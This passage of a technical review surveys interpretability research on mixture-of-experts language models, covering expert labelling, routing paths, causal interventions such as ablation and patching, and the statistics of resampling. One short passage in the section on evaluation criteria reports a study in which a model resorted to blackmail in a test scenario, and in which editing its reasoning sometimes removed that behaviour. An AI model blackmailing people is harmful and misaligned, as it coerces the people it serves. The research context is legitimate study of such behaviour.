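A second experiment replaced one word in a sentence. For example, "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" became either "splendid", which keeps the meaning, or "notable", which doesn't. In all six models, the routing for close substitutes overlapped more with the routing for the original word than the routing for poor substitutes did. This result alone doesn't show that context affects routing, because synonyms could have similar sets of experts even if routing depended only on the token. The word-sense result does show it, because the token stayed the same in that experiment.

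The effect is small, though. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so a difference of 0.05 on the chance-corrected scale corresponds to 0.05 × (8 − 0.25) ≈ 0.4 experts per layer. Most of the selected experts don't change with the sense of the word. Asking for a definition may also make the router's choices depend more on meaning than they do in ordinary text.

### Narrow tasks

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that an expert performs a specific operation, often within one domain, and is neither a domain specialist nor a token detector. They reached this view by starting with the parts of an expert and working up.

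An expert first turns the hidden state *h* into an inner vector,

$$a = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,h)$$

where Swish is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Another matrix then turns *a* into the expert's output. Each entry of *a* is a neuron. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. Researchers use the same two words for whole experts and for paths.

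Herbst and colleagues compared the neurons of six mixture-of-experts models with those of six ordinary (dense) models, which have one feed-forward network per layer. They chose 58 concepts, such as "verb", "superscript" and "function call", and initially collected 5,000 tokens for each, half of them examples of the concept. For each concept, they picked the *k* neurons whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If the classifier succeeds with *k* = 1, that single neuron is close to a detector for the concept.

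They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The experts' neurons did better than those of the dense models, and the gap was widest at *k* = 1. OLMoE scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which has about seven times as many active parameters. The neurons were also cleaner in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B, which selects 2 of 8 experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128.

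However, the method gives the experts some advantages. The reported score is the best one found anywhere in the model, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to search, while OLMo-7B has 32 layers. Each expert's classifier also uses only the tokens that the router sent to that expert, so the router has already done some of the sorting. This can also unbalance the examples. If 90% of an expert's tokens were examples of the concept and the researchers didn't rebalance them after routing, a classifier that always predicted the concept would have an F1 of 0.95.

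#### Labelling whole experts

Next, Herbst and colleagues had a language model write a one-sentence label for every expert in 14 layers of three models: OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. That comes to more than a thousand experts. They ranked passages by how much the expert added to the hidden state at its strongest token,

$$\text{score}(\text{passage}, j) = \max_{t \,\in\, \text{passage}} \; g_{t,j} \, \lVert f_j(h_t) \rVert$$

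where the double bars denote the length of the expert's output vector. This measure discounts tokens for which the router selected the expert but its output was near zero.

The labelling model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, received 20 of the 40 top passages and the three tokens that scored highest for the expert's output at each peak. The scores came from the logit lens, which converts a model's internal vector into next-token scores as if it were that model's final hidden state.

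The labels describe several kinds of work:

| Expert | When it is most active | What its output favours |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Chemical word parts, such as "amine" in "glutamine" | Continuations of rare chemical terms |
| ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | "and" in "boots and the like" | "like", "alike" |
| OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Legal and patent documents | "patents", "applications", "inventor" |
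| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Inside LaTeX formatting | Closing brackets |
| Qwen3, layer 44, expert 12 | Iranian administrative geography | Place names and census phrases |

To score a label, a second model judged whether each of 20 passages fitted it. Ten were among the expert's own top passages, and ten were passages on which other experts in the same layer had been active. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8. Answering "yes" every time would give 0.67, so the labels clearly contain information, but they can improve on that baseline by less than a scale from 0 to 1 suggests.

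One of the failed labels described only part of what its expert does. For this OLMoE expert, 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", and the labeling model wrote a label about abbreviations. But the expert also completed "jungle" from "j" and "answers" from "An". The label had perfect precision but a recall of only 0.3.

#### The trigger-and-target test

A label can describe the passages that most activate an expert without describing how the expert affects the output. Herbst and colleagues therefore used the labels to write new sentences, each with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They tested ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers, with 20 sentences per expert.

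To measure the effect, they used direct logit attribution. A model's score for a possible next token is roughly a sum of contributions from its layers, so one can estimate how much came straight from one expert:

$$A_{j \to t} \approx \text{LN}\big(g_j f_j(h)\big)^{\top} u_t$$

Here *u<sub>t</sub>* is the vector that the model uses to score token *t*, and LN is a linear approximation of the normalisation step before scoring. In most cases, the labelled expert was the largest contributor to the target word in its layer, or at least among the top eight. On control sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select the labelled expert in 80% of cases.

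Both figures need a baseline. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts and the other 56 contribute zero, so any selected expert that contributes positively to the target will rank in the top eight. Only ranking first shows that an expert contributed more than the others. If the router used all experts equally, each would be absent from 87.5% of random tokens, so the 80% absence in the controls is unremarkable. The contrast with the matched sentences is stronger evidence, because the router consistently selected the labelled expert on those.

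Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but their method divides up the score from a single run without changing anything inside the model. It doesn't measure whether the model would still have predicted "room" without the expert, and it leaves out any effect the expert had through later layers.

#### Tasks or domains?

To test whether experts specialise broadly or narrowly, they grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related tokens. For each expert, they compared the mix of clusters with the average for its layer, once for the tokens the expert received and once for the tokens its output favoured. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes *P* and *Q* and 1 for mixes with nothing in common:

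$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In OLMoE's late layers, the scores for favoured tokens rose sharply, and they were far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues read this as evidence for narrow tasks.

Some of that gap comes from the measure, because splitting categories can raise the divergence but never lower it. For example, if a layer uses four clusters equally and an expert uses only the first and third, the divergence is 0.31. Merging the first cluster with the second and the third with the fourth reduces it to 0. The clusters in the study aren't exact subdivisions of each other, but a similar rise is still likely. The result therefore suggests that late experts favour particular groups of tokens,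 but the gap overstates how narrow they are.

### Bundles of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues agree that experts respond to fine-grained patterns, but they argue that each expert must handle several, because text contains far more of these patterns than any layer has experts. What they call the domain specialisation hypothesis holds that an expert's patterns are related, as anatomy and diseases are. They propose instead that the patterns are mostly unrelated, which they call the superposed specialisation hypothesis. For example, one expert they examined responds to both programming directives in C and "spices and herbs".

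They offer two reasons why training might produce such mixtures. First, recipes and C code rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with little risk of interference. Second, load balancing over small batches can spread each field over many experts, as it did in experiments by Qiu and colleagues. The second reason may not apply to every model, since OLMoE's training batches contained 4 million tokens.

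To test the hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predict when each expert is selected. They had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered one coherent domain, all 20 of its features should fall in a single cluster. On average, an expert's features fell in 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Random assignment would give about 16.6.

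The features are therefore more related than they would be by chance, but far from uniform. Requiring a domain to fit in a single cluster is also strict, because a broad subject such as medicine could easily fill several of the 50 clusters.

#### How RouterInterp explains an expert

The method has three stages:

1. For each expert, estimate how much removing each feature would change whether the router selects the expert, and keep the 45 most influential features.
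2. For each of these features, collect passages in which the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and others in which the feature is active but the router doesn't.
3. Have a language model compare the two sets and write one description of when the expert runs.

The passages without the expert are important because they show when the router doesn't select it. If the word "bank" activates a feature but the router selects the expert only for river banks, the language model can include that restriction because it sees examples of both kinds.

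A second language model then uses the description to judge 100 new passages per expert, 15 of which contain tokens sent to that expert. The mean F1 on gpt-oss-20b is 0.49, compared with 0.30 for a method that lists the 100 tokens most often sent to each expert. The latest version of the paper reports a relative gain in F1 of about 65%, although the abstract calls it detection accuracy. The conference page for an earlier version of *RouterInterp* gives 57%.

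Much of the gain doesn't depend on the features. When a language model described whole passages that activated an expert, without any features, the mean F1 was 0.42. Adding the features raised it by 18%. Even with the features, precision on gpt-oss-20b was 0.47, so more than half of the passages that matched a description didn't involve the expert. The mean F1 was higher on OLMoE, at 0.60.

### One labelling method under two tests

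Lasy and colleagues also applied their test to the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues. The method had a mean F1 of 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where it did worse than the simple token list. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts.

The mix of passages accounts for part of this difference. Suppose a label matches 80% of an expert's passages and wrongly matches 20% of all others. In a test with ten of the expert's passages and ten others, it has 8 hits, 2 misses and 2 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. With 15 of the expert's passages and 85 others, it has 12 hits, 3 misses and 17 false alarms, and its F1 falls to 0.55 even though the label is just as good. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.67 in the first test and 0.26 in the second.

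More importantly, the two methods differ in which passages they count as an expert's own. Herbst and colleagues split their collection of 2 million tokens into about 62,500 passages and, for each expert, kept the 40 that drew the strongest response. Both the label and its positive test cases come from those 40. RouterInterp draws its positive cases from any passage that contains a token sent to the expert. An expert could respond most strongly to closing brackets in LaTeX and still run on many other tokens, responding to them less strongly.

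The finding about clean neurons doesn't show that an expert has a single use either. One neuron in an expert could respond only to spices and another only to C code. Both would be monosemantic, but the expert would have two unrelated uses. As Lasy and colleagues point out, an expert might represent each of its features cleanly while the router sends it a mixture of inputs.

### Paths across layers

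Even if single experts have mixed uses, the combination of experts across layers may be more specific. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) followed 500 instances of the colon through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording only the top-scoring expert in each layer. Some colons introduced a type in program code, as in "a: int", others introduced a list or explanation, and the rest separated hours from minutes. Although the token was always the same, its three uses followed visibly different groups of paths.

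The three uses of the colon also occur in different kinds of text, such as program code, ordinary prose and server logs, so the paths might partly reflect the surrounding document rather than the colon's function.

#### What the router can read

Ye and colleagues explain the paths by splitting each hidden state in two:

$$h = h_{\text{vis}} + h_{\text{blind}}, \qquad W h_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

The visible part lies in the directions that the router's matrix *W* responds to. The blind part is perpendicular to all of them, so it can't affect which experts the router selects in that layer, but the selected experts receive both parts. In gpt-oss-20b, the visible part covers at most 32 of the 2,880 dimensions.

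The split is exact, and Ye and colleagues used it in six models to train classifiers that predict the top expert from each part. The visible part predicted the current layer's expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35%. The blind part predicted the next layer's expert 65% to 75% of the time. They conclude that each layer's router reads different directions, and that the experts' outputs help produce what the next router reads. Each layer therefore sorts tokens by a different criterion, and the combination of choices across layers can be much more specific than any one choice.

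The blind part also predicted the current layer's expert about 67% of the time, though it can't influence that choice. Information can therefore predict routing well without causing it.

#### What tokens on the same path have in common

Ye and colleagues then grouped about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens by their top experts in layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. One path included "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another included "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and a Chinese term for blood fats. Brand names such as "Adidas" and "McDonald" shared a path.

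Sorting tokens this finely should produce narrow groups, because nine layers with 32 possible top experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, far more than there were tokens. The control experiment is therefore more informative than the examples. Ye and colleagues sorted the visible part, the blind part and the whole hidden state into 32 clusters per layer, and grouped tokens that stayed together across the same nine layers. An automatic scorer judged at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three cases.

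Groups based on the blind part were mostly repeats of one word, with an average of 1.1 distinct tokens in a sample of ten. The average was 1.4 for groups based on the whole hidden state. Groups based on the visible part averaged 4.3 and brought together different words with a similar function. This is good evidence that routing in the middle layers depends on more than spelling, but weaker evidence that paths are uniquely meaningful, since the other two groupings were just as easy to interpret.

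*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) suggests that models may not need very specific paths to perform well. Models that could use only the 500 most frequent paths, identified early in training, had an average accuracy of 48.9% on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.7% for models with no restriction. With only ten paths, accuracy was 46.2%. With so few paths, each must carry tokens with many different functions, and the model has to distinguish these tokens in the hidden state.

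### Where the findings conflict

Several of these studies seem to disagree mainly because they examine different units or different tokens.

| Source | Unit | Where it looks | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | Set of selected experts | One word in different contexts | Meaning has a small effect on routing |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Group of experts in a layer | Last token of exam questions | The same experts dominate in every domain |
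| Herbst and colleagues | Single expert | Passages with its strongest output | Narrow task |
| Lasy and colleagues | Single expert | Any passage sent to it | Bundle of unrelated features |
| Ye and colleagues | Top experts across layers | Tokens that share a path | Common function |

The small effects that Olson and colleagues found are compatible with the distinct paths that Ye and colleagues found. Suppose two uses of a word have the same top expert in each layer 90% of the time. If the layers were independent, the two uses would share a nine-layer path only 39% of the time, because 0.9<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.39. With 80% agreement per layer, they would share it 13% of the time. Real layers aren't independent, but small differences can still add up to separate paths.

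The dispute over single experts is more substantial. Both sides tested OLMoE, and the labels that described the experts' strongest responses were poor predictors of when the experts ran. On present evidence, a single task summarizes an expert's strongest responses fairly well but not its ordinary use. An atlas adds up routing over all tokens, so a bright cell usually reflects ordinary use.

The findings on language also conflict. Ye and colleagues found that a text's language is mostly in the blind part of the hidden state, especially in the middle layers, and argue that it doesn't drive routing there. But Salomone and colleagues found an Arabic family whose removal selectively harmed Arabic. The two studies used different models, and Ye and colleagues found more information about language in the visible part in the first and last layers. An atlas that treats a family as one list for the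 whole model can't show whether the family's preference comes from those layers.

### When an expert runs and what it adds

Some labels predict when the router will choose an expert, such as "runs inside LaTeX formatting", while others describe how the expert changes the output, such as "makes closing brackets more likely". Knowing when an expert runs is not always enough to predict its effect. Herbst and colleagues found that expert 76 in layer 24 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to explanations and causal reasoning on any topic, but its output favours Chinese tokens almost exclusively.

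Heatmaps of routing mass and RouterInterp's descriptions cover only the first kind of label. The groups that Ye and colleagues found also cover only the first kind, because experts can change tokens on the same path in different ways. Herbst and colleagues cover both kinds, since they choose passages by the strength of the expert's output and give the labelling model the tokens that this output promotes. But they can identify those tokens reliably only in the middle and late layers, because the logit lens is inaccurate in early ones.

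Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens that are similar or tokens that need similar processing. If routers group tokens by the processing they need, a label for when an expert runs would also indicate something about what it does. Ye and colleagues also leave open whether the separation between the visible and blind parts extends to the model's behaviour. Athmaram and colleagues tested the effect of paths by forcing tokens onto them, including a path for colons in clock times and others for religion and money.

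## What would it take to explain answers by an atlas?

Of the 64 rollouts of 17 × 24, 40 end in 408, 20 in 308 and 4 in 418. Suppose an atlas shows that one expert ran in 36 of the 40 rollouts that end in 408, but in only 6 of the other 24. The answer is right in 36 of the 42 rollouts with the expert (86%) and in 4 of the 22 without it (18%). The expert may help produce the right answer, or it may only respond to a correctly carried digit that the model has already written. If it only responds to the digit, switching it off would leave the split at 40, 20 and 4.

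### Association and intervention

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls the rungs of a ladder. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder to research on the insides of language models. On the lowest rung, association, one asks whether the answer varies with the routing. On the next, intervention, one asks whether the answer changes when somebody changes the routing. With *R* for the routing and *a* for an answer, the two quantities are

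$$P(a \mid R = r) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(a \mid \text{do}(R = r))$$

The left-hand quantity is the frequency of *a* among rollouts whose routing happened to be *r*, while the right-hand quantity is its frequency after a researcher sets the routing to *r*. An atlas contains only left-hand quantities. In the example, the left-hand value for 408 is 86% when the expert runs, but the right-hand value could still be the original 62.5%.

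Joshi and colleagues use refusals as their example. If a classifier can predict from a layer's hidden states whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the hidden states changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that researchers have found the one mechanism behind refusal. Joshi and colleagues also rated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods supported, though this result depended on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes".

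The third rung concerns single cases, such as whether one rollout that ended in 308 would have ended in 408 with different routing. Sampling complicates this question. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) recommends treating the draw of each token as truly random, however the software generates its random numbers. On that view, different routing would have changed the rollout's chance of ending in 408 but would not have determined its ending. A question about how often each answer appears fits the second rung much better.

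### The causal graph

A network's own computation can serve as a causal graph, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, explain. Any component that lies between the input and the output is a possible mediator, meaning that part of the input's effect may pass through it. For a mixture-of-experts model, the graph has these arrows:

- The prompt shapes the hidden state.
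- The hidden state determines the routing.
- The routing affects the answer by deciding which experts transform the hidden state, and with what weights.
- The hidden state also affects the answer by other routes: through attention, through any shared experts, and along the residual path, which carries the old hidden state forward when the layer adds its result.
- Each sampled token becomes part of the text and so affects all later hidden states and routing.

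The hidden state is therefore a common cause of the routing and the answer, and could make them vary together even if the routing contributed nothing to the answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that similar hidden states are enough to explain similar expert use, because a router is only a linear map. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* reports that routing near the end of a response aligns with the final answer, but this finding is consistent with routing either affecting the answer or having no effect on it. Distinguishing these possibilities requires changing the routing while keeping the hidden state that the router reads fixed. The reverse test, which changes the hidden state while keeping the routing fixed, measures how much the hidden state affects the answer other than through the routing.

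Mueller and colleagues measure a mediator's contribution by its indirect effect. If *m* is the frequency of 408 for the prompt *x*, *r*<sub>1</sub> is the natural routing and *r*<sub>2</sub> is a substitute, the indirect effect is

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid R = r_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(R = r_2))$$

Changing the routing in one layer changes the hidden state that the next layer receives, and later routers may then select different experts. The measured effect includes the effects of these later changes unless the researcher also holds the later routing constant.

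A brief intervention can have a lasting effect because each sampled token becomes input for later ones. Athmaram and colleagues steered colons in program code towards experts that usually process clock times. Steering only the first four generated tokens raised the share of digits in a 12-token output from about 9% to 60%, compared with 79% when they steered every token. Digits already in the text make further digits likely.

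Testing each link in a causal chain separately doesn't show that the first step affects the last. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him, and survives because he ducked. The boulder did not save his life, since he would have survived without it. Similarly, an expert could change the routing in the next layer, and that routing could affect the answer, yet removing the expert could leave the answer unchanged.

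### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation means switching off chosen experts. Salomone and colleagues do this by barring the router from selecting them. Another method lets the router choose as usual but replaces the chosen experts' output with zeros. The layer with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 normally gives expert 1 a weight of 0.73 and expert 2 a weight of 0.27. If expert 1 is barred, the router selects experts 2 and 3, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Any change in the answers could then come from the loss of expert 1, the extra weight on expert 2 or the addition of expert 3. Zeroing expert 1 avoids the substitution, but the layer then returns only 0.27 times the output of expert 2, which may be a much smaller vector than later layers ever receive.

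*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, comes with a warning that setting a component's output to zero always takes the network outside its normal range. Researchers can instead replace the output with its average, but *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that averages are also far from any value the component would really produce.

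Activation patching avoids invented values by copying a real one from another run. The other run must contain different text, because two rollouts with the same text so far have practically the same hidden states, and copying between them does almost nothing. One could copy between 17 × 24, whose answer is 408, and 17 × 34, whose answer is 578. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Noising copies a value from the 17 × 34 run into the 17 × 24 run to test whether 408 disappears. Denoising copies a value from the 17 × 24 run into the 17 × 34 run to test whether 408 appears. The copied value can be a hidden state, one expert's output or the routing state alone.

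Routing steering adds a bias *s* to a chosen expert's router score *r<sub>j</sub>* and leaves the experts themselves unchanged. In the same layer, adding 2 to expert 3's score raises it from 0.5 to 2.5. Expert 3 then runs with a weight of 0.62, expert 1's weight drops to 0.38, and expert 2 no longer runs.

| Intervention | What a change in the answers supports | What remains possible if nothing changes |
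|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The model needed the expert on these prompts | Another expert took over |
| Noising | The model needed the original value | The same information arrived by another route |
| Denoising | The copied value is enough to bring back the answer in that run | The value works only together with a second one |
| Routing steering | Selecting the expert can move the answers | The expert matters, but not at that layer or weight |

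Joshi and colleagues are stricter about necessity. An average fall over many prompts shows that the intervention matters, but not that any particular answer depended on the component. They consider using both noising and denoising a practical step towards that stronger claim. They also treat successful steering as evidence of a way to control the output, which may not be how the model produces it when nobody intervenes.

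### When either of two experts is enough

Suppose experts A and B both raise the score of the correct digit relative to its only serious rival. Without them, the correct digit trails by 1 point, and each expert adds 4. The probability of the correct digit is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−gap</sup>), which gives:

| Experts running | Gap in score | Probability of the correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 99.9% |
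| Only one of them | 3 | 95.3% |
| Neither | −1 | 26.9% |

Removing either expert alone lowers the answer's probability by less than 5 percentage points, while removing both lowers it by 73. A researcher who tests one expert at a time could easily conclude that neither matters. Mueller recommends adding components where they are inactive, as well as removing them. Adding expert A when both are absent raises the probability by 68 points.

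The measure also matters, because a researcher who records scores instead of probabilities would find both experts. Removing either one lowers the gap by 4 of the 8 points they supply together. Mueller concedes that effects in neural networks usually add up in this way, and that nobody had yet shown several fully redundant causes acting at once in a large language model.

Backup components, which contribute little until something disables the main component, are better documented. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, one study found that backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution, which makes the main component look less than a third as important as it is. Barring an expert always causes a similar substitution, because the router immediately selects the next-ranked expert instead. Redundancy can also be extensive. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026)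 found that removing seven of a token's eight active experts from a single early or middle layer of OLMoE had little average effect on prediction.

Removing experts in groups helps, but there are too many groups to try them all. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, which form almost 19 million pairs. Even if an atlas proves nothing by itself, researchers could use it to choose which experts to remove together.

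### Measuring a change in the answers

Total variation distance measures how far an intervention moves the answer distribution. For the distributions *P* before and *Q* after, it is

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

If the split of 40, 20 and 4 becomes 30, 30 and 4, the distance is ½ × (10 + 10 + 0)/64 ≈ 0.16. About 16% of the rollouts would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is the same if ten rollouts change their answer from 308 to 408, so the individual frequencies need to be reported with it.

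Some studies use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure how much one sentence of a model's reasoning affects its final decision. Unless the researcher adjusts the counts, the divergence becomes infinite if an answer appears after the intervention but never before it, whereas total variation stays between 0 and 1.

By chance alone, two samples of 64 rollouts from the same model would have an average distance of about 0.08. For the shift from 40/20/4 to 30/30/4, a chi-squared test gives a *p*-value of about 0.18, so an unchanged model would produce a difference at least this large nearly one time in five.

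#### What sampling costs

The number of rollouts *n* needed in each condition to detect a change from frequency *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \big[p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real change. A fall from 50% to 45% requires 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560 rollouts per condition. A fall from 50% to 40% requires only about 385, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the cost.

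Each condition needs its own rollouts, so testing one expert family against a baseline and ten random sets of experts would take 12 × 1,560, or almost 19,000, rollouts for a single prompt. Published studies of reasoning use far fewer. Macar and colleagues sampled 100 rollouts per sentence in their main experiments, as did *Thought Anchors* (2025). With 100 rollouts in each of two conditions, the smallest fall from 50% that a comparison would reliably detect is about 19 percentage points.

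Pooling can reduce the amount of resampling needed. To study how a model judges job applicants, Macar and colleagues resampled only once from each sentence of 500 rollouts per prompt and averaged over clusters of similar sentences. Pooling over prompts is riskier for an atlas, because an intervention could make the right answer more common on one prompt and rarer on another, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

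Researchers can also fix the first part of a rollout and sample only the rest. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) does this to estimate how the answer distribution changes as the reasoning gets longer, keeping the sampling settings the same throughout. An experimenter could start changing the routing at a chosen point and compare the continuations with and without the change.

#### Scoring a fixed answer

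A much cheaper method is to supply the answer and compute its negative log-likelihood,

$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_n \ln p(t_n \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

Computing the NLL of an answer takes one run of the model and involves no random draws. If an intervention lowers the probability of a one-token answer from 50% to 45%, the NLL rises by ln(0.50/0.45) ≈ 0.105, which can be measured with one run before the intervention and one after.

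Scoring a single solution takes less compute because it ignores every other route to the answer. Suppose 20 of the 40 correct rollouts compute 340 + 68 and the other 20 compute 240 + 168, each in a fixed wording. If an intervention changes the split to 30 and 10, the NLL of the 240 + 168 solution rises by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, although 408 is as common as before. Scoring "408" immediately after the question avoids choosing a solution, but it measures what the model would answer without any working. *Thought Anchors* therefore reports a sentence's importance for a forced answer separately from its importance in resampled rollouts.

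### Choosing a fair comparison

Removing almost any large part of a model does some damage, so the damage from removing one part means little without a comparison to removing others. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made such comparisons for circuits, small subnetworks that supposedly perform one task. They tested whether removing a proposed circuit does more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits of the same size. They drew 100 random circuits, and to pass at their 5% significance level, removing the proposed circuit must do more damage than removing at least 96 of them.

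The result depends on where the random circuits come from. All four circuits that earlier researchers had found in Transformers passed when Shi and colleagues drew random circuits from the rest of the model. One failed when they drew from the whole model, where a random circuit can include parts of the proposed one. For two circuits, under one method of removal, removing the proposed circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

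Comparing the removal of a family of experts with the removal of an equal number of random experts may not be fair. A random set of 16 from 128 experts receives 12.5% of a layer's routing mass on average, but a high-lift family may receive several times as much on its own kind of text. Removing the family then disturbs more of the computation, regardless of what its experts do. Controls that match frequency of use or output size, such as those by Athmaram and colleagues, handle this better.

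### Six criteria

The following list is this reference's own synthesis of the work above. An atlas explains how often a model gives each answer to the extent that it meets these criteria:

1. The atlas states the direction and size of the effect beforehand. It might predict, for instance, that barring certain experts will cut 408 from 62% to about 45% and that 308 will gain the difference. Salomone and colleagues stated beforehand which ability each family should affect, but not how large the effects would be.
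2. The effect is larger than that of matched controls. The number of controls matters too. If a family were no different from a random set, it would still have the largest effect of eleven sets about 9% of the time.
3. The effect is selective. Salomone and colleagues required the largest side effect to be at most a third of the intended one. The exact threshold is arbitrary, but without one, an intervention that damaged the model's arithmetic in general could pass as an explanation of one wrong answer.
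4. The effect survives a change of texts and of measure. In Command A+, the mathematics family looked selective by the likelihood of fixed solutions, but removing it also hurt general reasoning when Salomone and colleagues measured accuracy.
5. The intervention stays within natural routing. When Athmaram and colleagues steered strongly, the chosen expert's gate weight was about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for an expert that ranks first naturally.
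6. The effect appears in sampled answers as well as in the next-token distribution.

Unnatural interventions can overstate or understate the importance of what they change. An excessive gate weight may exaggerate what an expert does in ordinary use. Macar and colleagues found the opposite problem when they edited a model's written reasoning. Sentences that they wrote themselves or took from other contexts had little effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point sometimes eliminated the behaviour. Their experiment changed text rather than routing, but it shows that a weak result from an artificial intervention doesn't prove that the target is unimportant.

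Predicting the size of an effect is probably the hardest requirement, because an atlas contains no rule for converting routing mass into answer frequencies. A lift of 3 could correspond to a change of 20 points or none. Researchers would have to estimate the relationship between the two by intervening on some prompts, then use it to predict the results on others.

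## Do the experts an atlas highlights matter when they are removed?

An atlas can correctly record where experts run without showing which ones the model depends on. Researchers have tested this by removing experts and measuring importance and selectivity. Importance is how much worse the model predicts without certain experts than without others. Selectivity is how far the harm stays within one kind of text. An expert could be important but not selective if removing it worsened predictions on every kind of text.

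### Do busy experts matter more?

Engmann and colleagues tested importance in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They chose four statistics that developers use for pruning, which means permanently deleting experts to save memory:

- how often the router selects the expert;
- how large the expert's activations are;
- its average gate weight on the tokens it processes;
- how much its activations vary.

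They computed these statistics over a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then, for each statistic in each layer they tested, they sampled 200 token positions. At each position they looked only at the experts that the router had selected there. They replaced the output of the highest-ranked one with zero and recorded the change Δ in the negative log-likelihood of the actual next token. They then did the same to the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic indicates importance, the first removal should do more harm:

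$$D_t = \Delta_t(\text{highest}) - \Delta_t(\text{lowest}), \qquad d = \frac{\text{mean of } D_t}{\text{standard deviation of } D_t}$$

The ratio *d* is Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of effect size. If the differences followed a bell curve, *d* = 0.17 would mean that the highest-ranked expert was the more important of the two at about 57% of positions, compared with 50% for a statistic unrelated to importance.

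Four statistics in five layers of three models give 60 combinations, and about three of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Engmann and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold to 0.25% and required a second test, which depends less on extreme values, to agree. No combination met both requirements. They report every effect as below *d* = 0.17 in the abstract on the workshop's page, but below 0.23 in the full paper. A single result would account for the gap, since variation in activations in the last layer of the Qwen model had a *d* of 0.222 but failed the second test.

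The statistics may still contain some information. In the published tables, 44 of the 60 effects are positive. For the size of activations, 14 of 15 are positive, with an average *d* of about 0.065. An average that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the 15 results were independent, which they may not be. Even if the effect is real, it is nearly useless in practice, because it would identify the more important of two experts only about 53% of the time.

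#### The gate-weight control

To show that their test could detect an effect, Engmann and colleagues also ranked the selected experts by their gate weight at the token being tested. This can't serve as a pruning rule, because nobody knows that weight before running the model. In OLMoE's last layer, the expert with the larger weight mattered more (*d* = 0.231, *p* = 0.0013). No other layer in any of the three models passed the corrected threshold.

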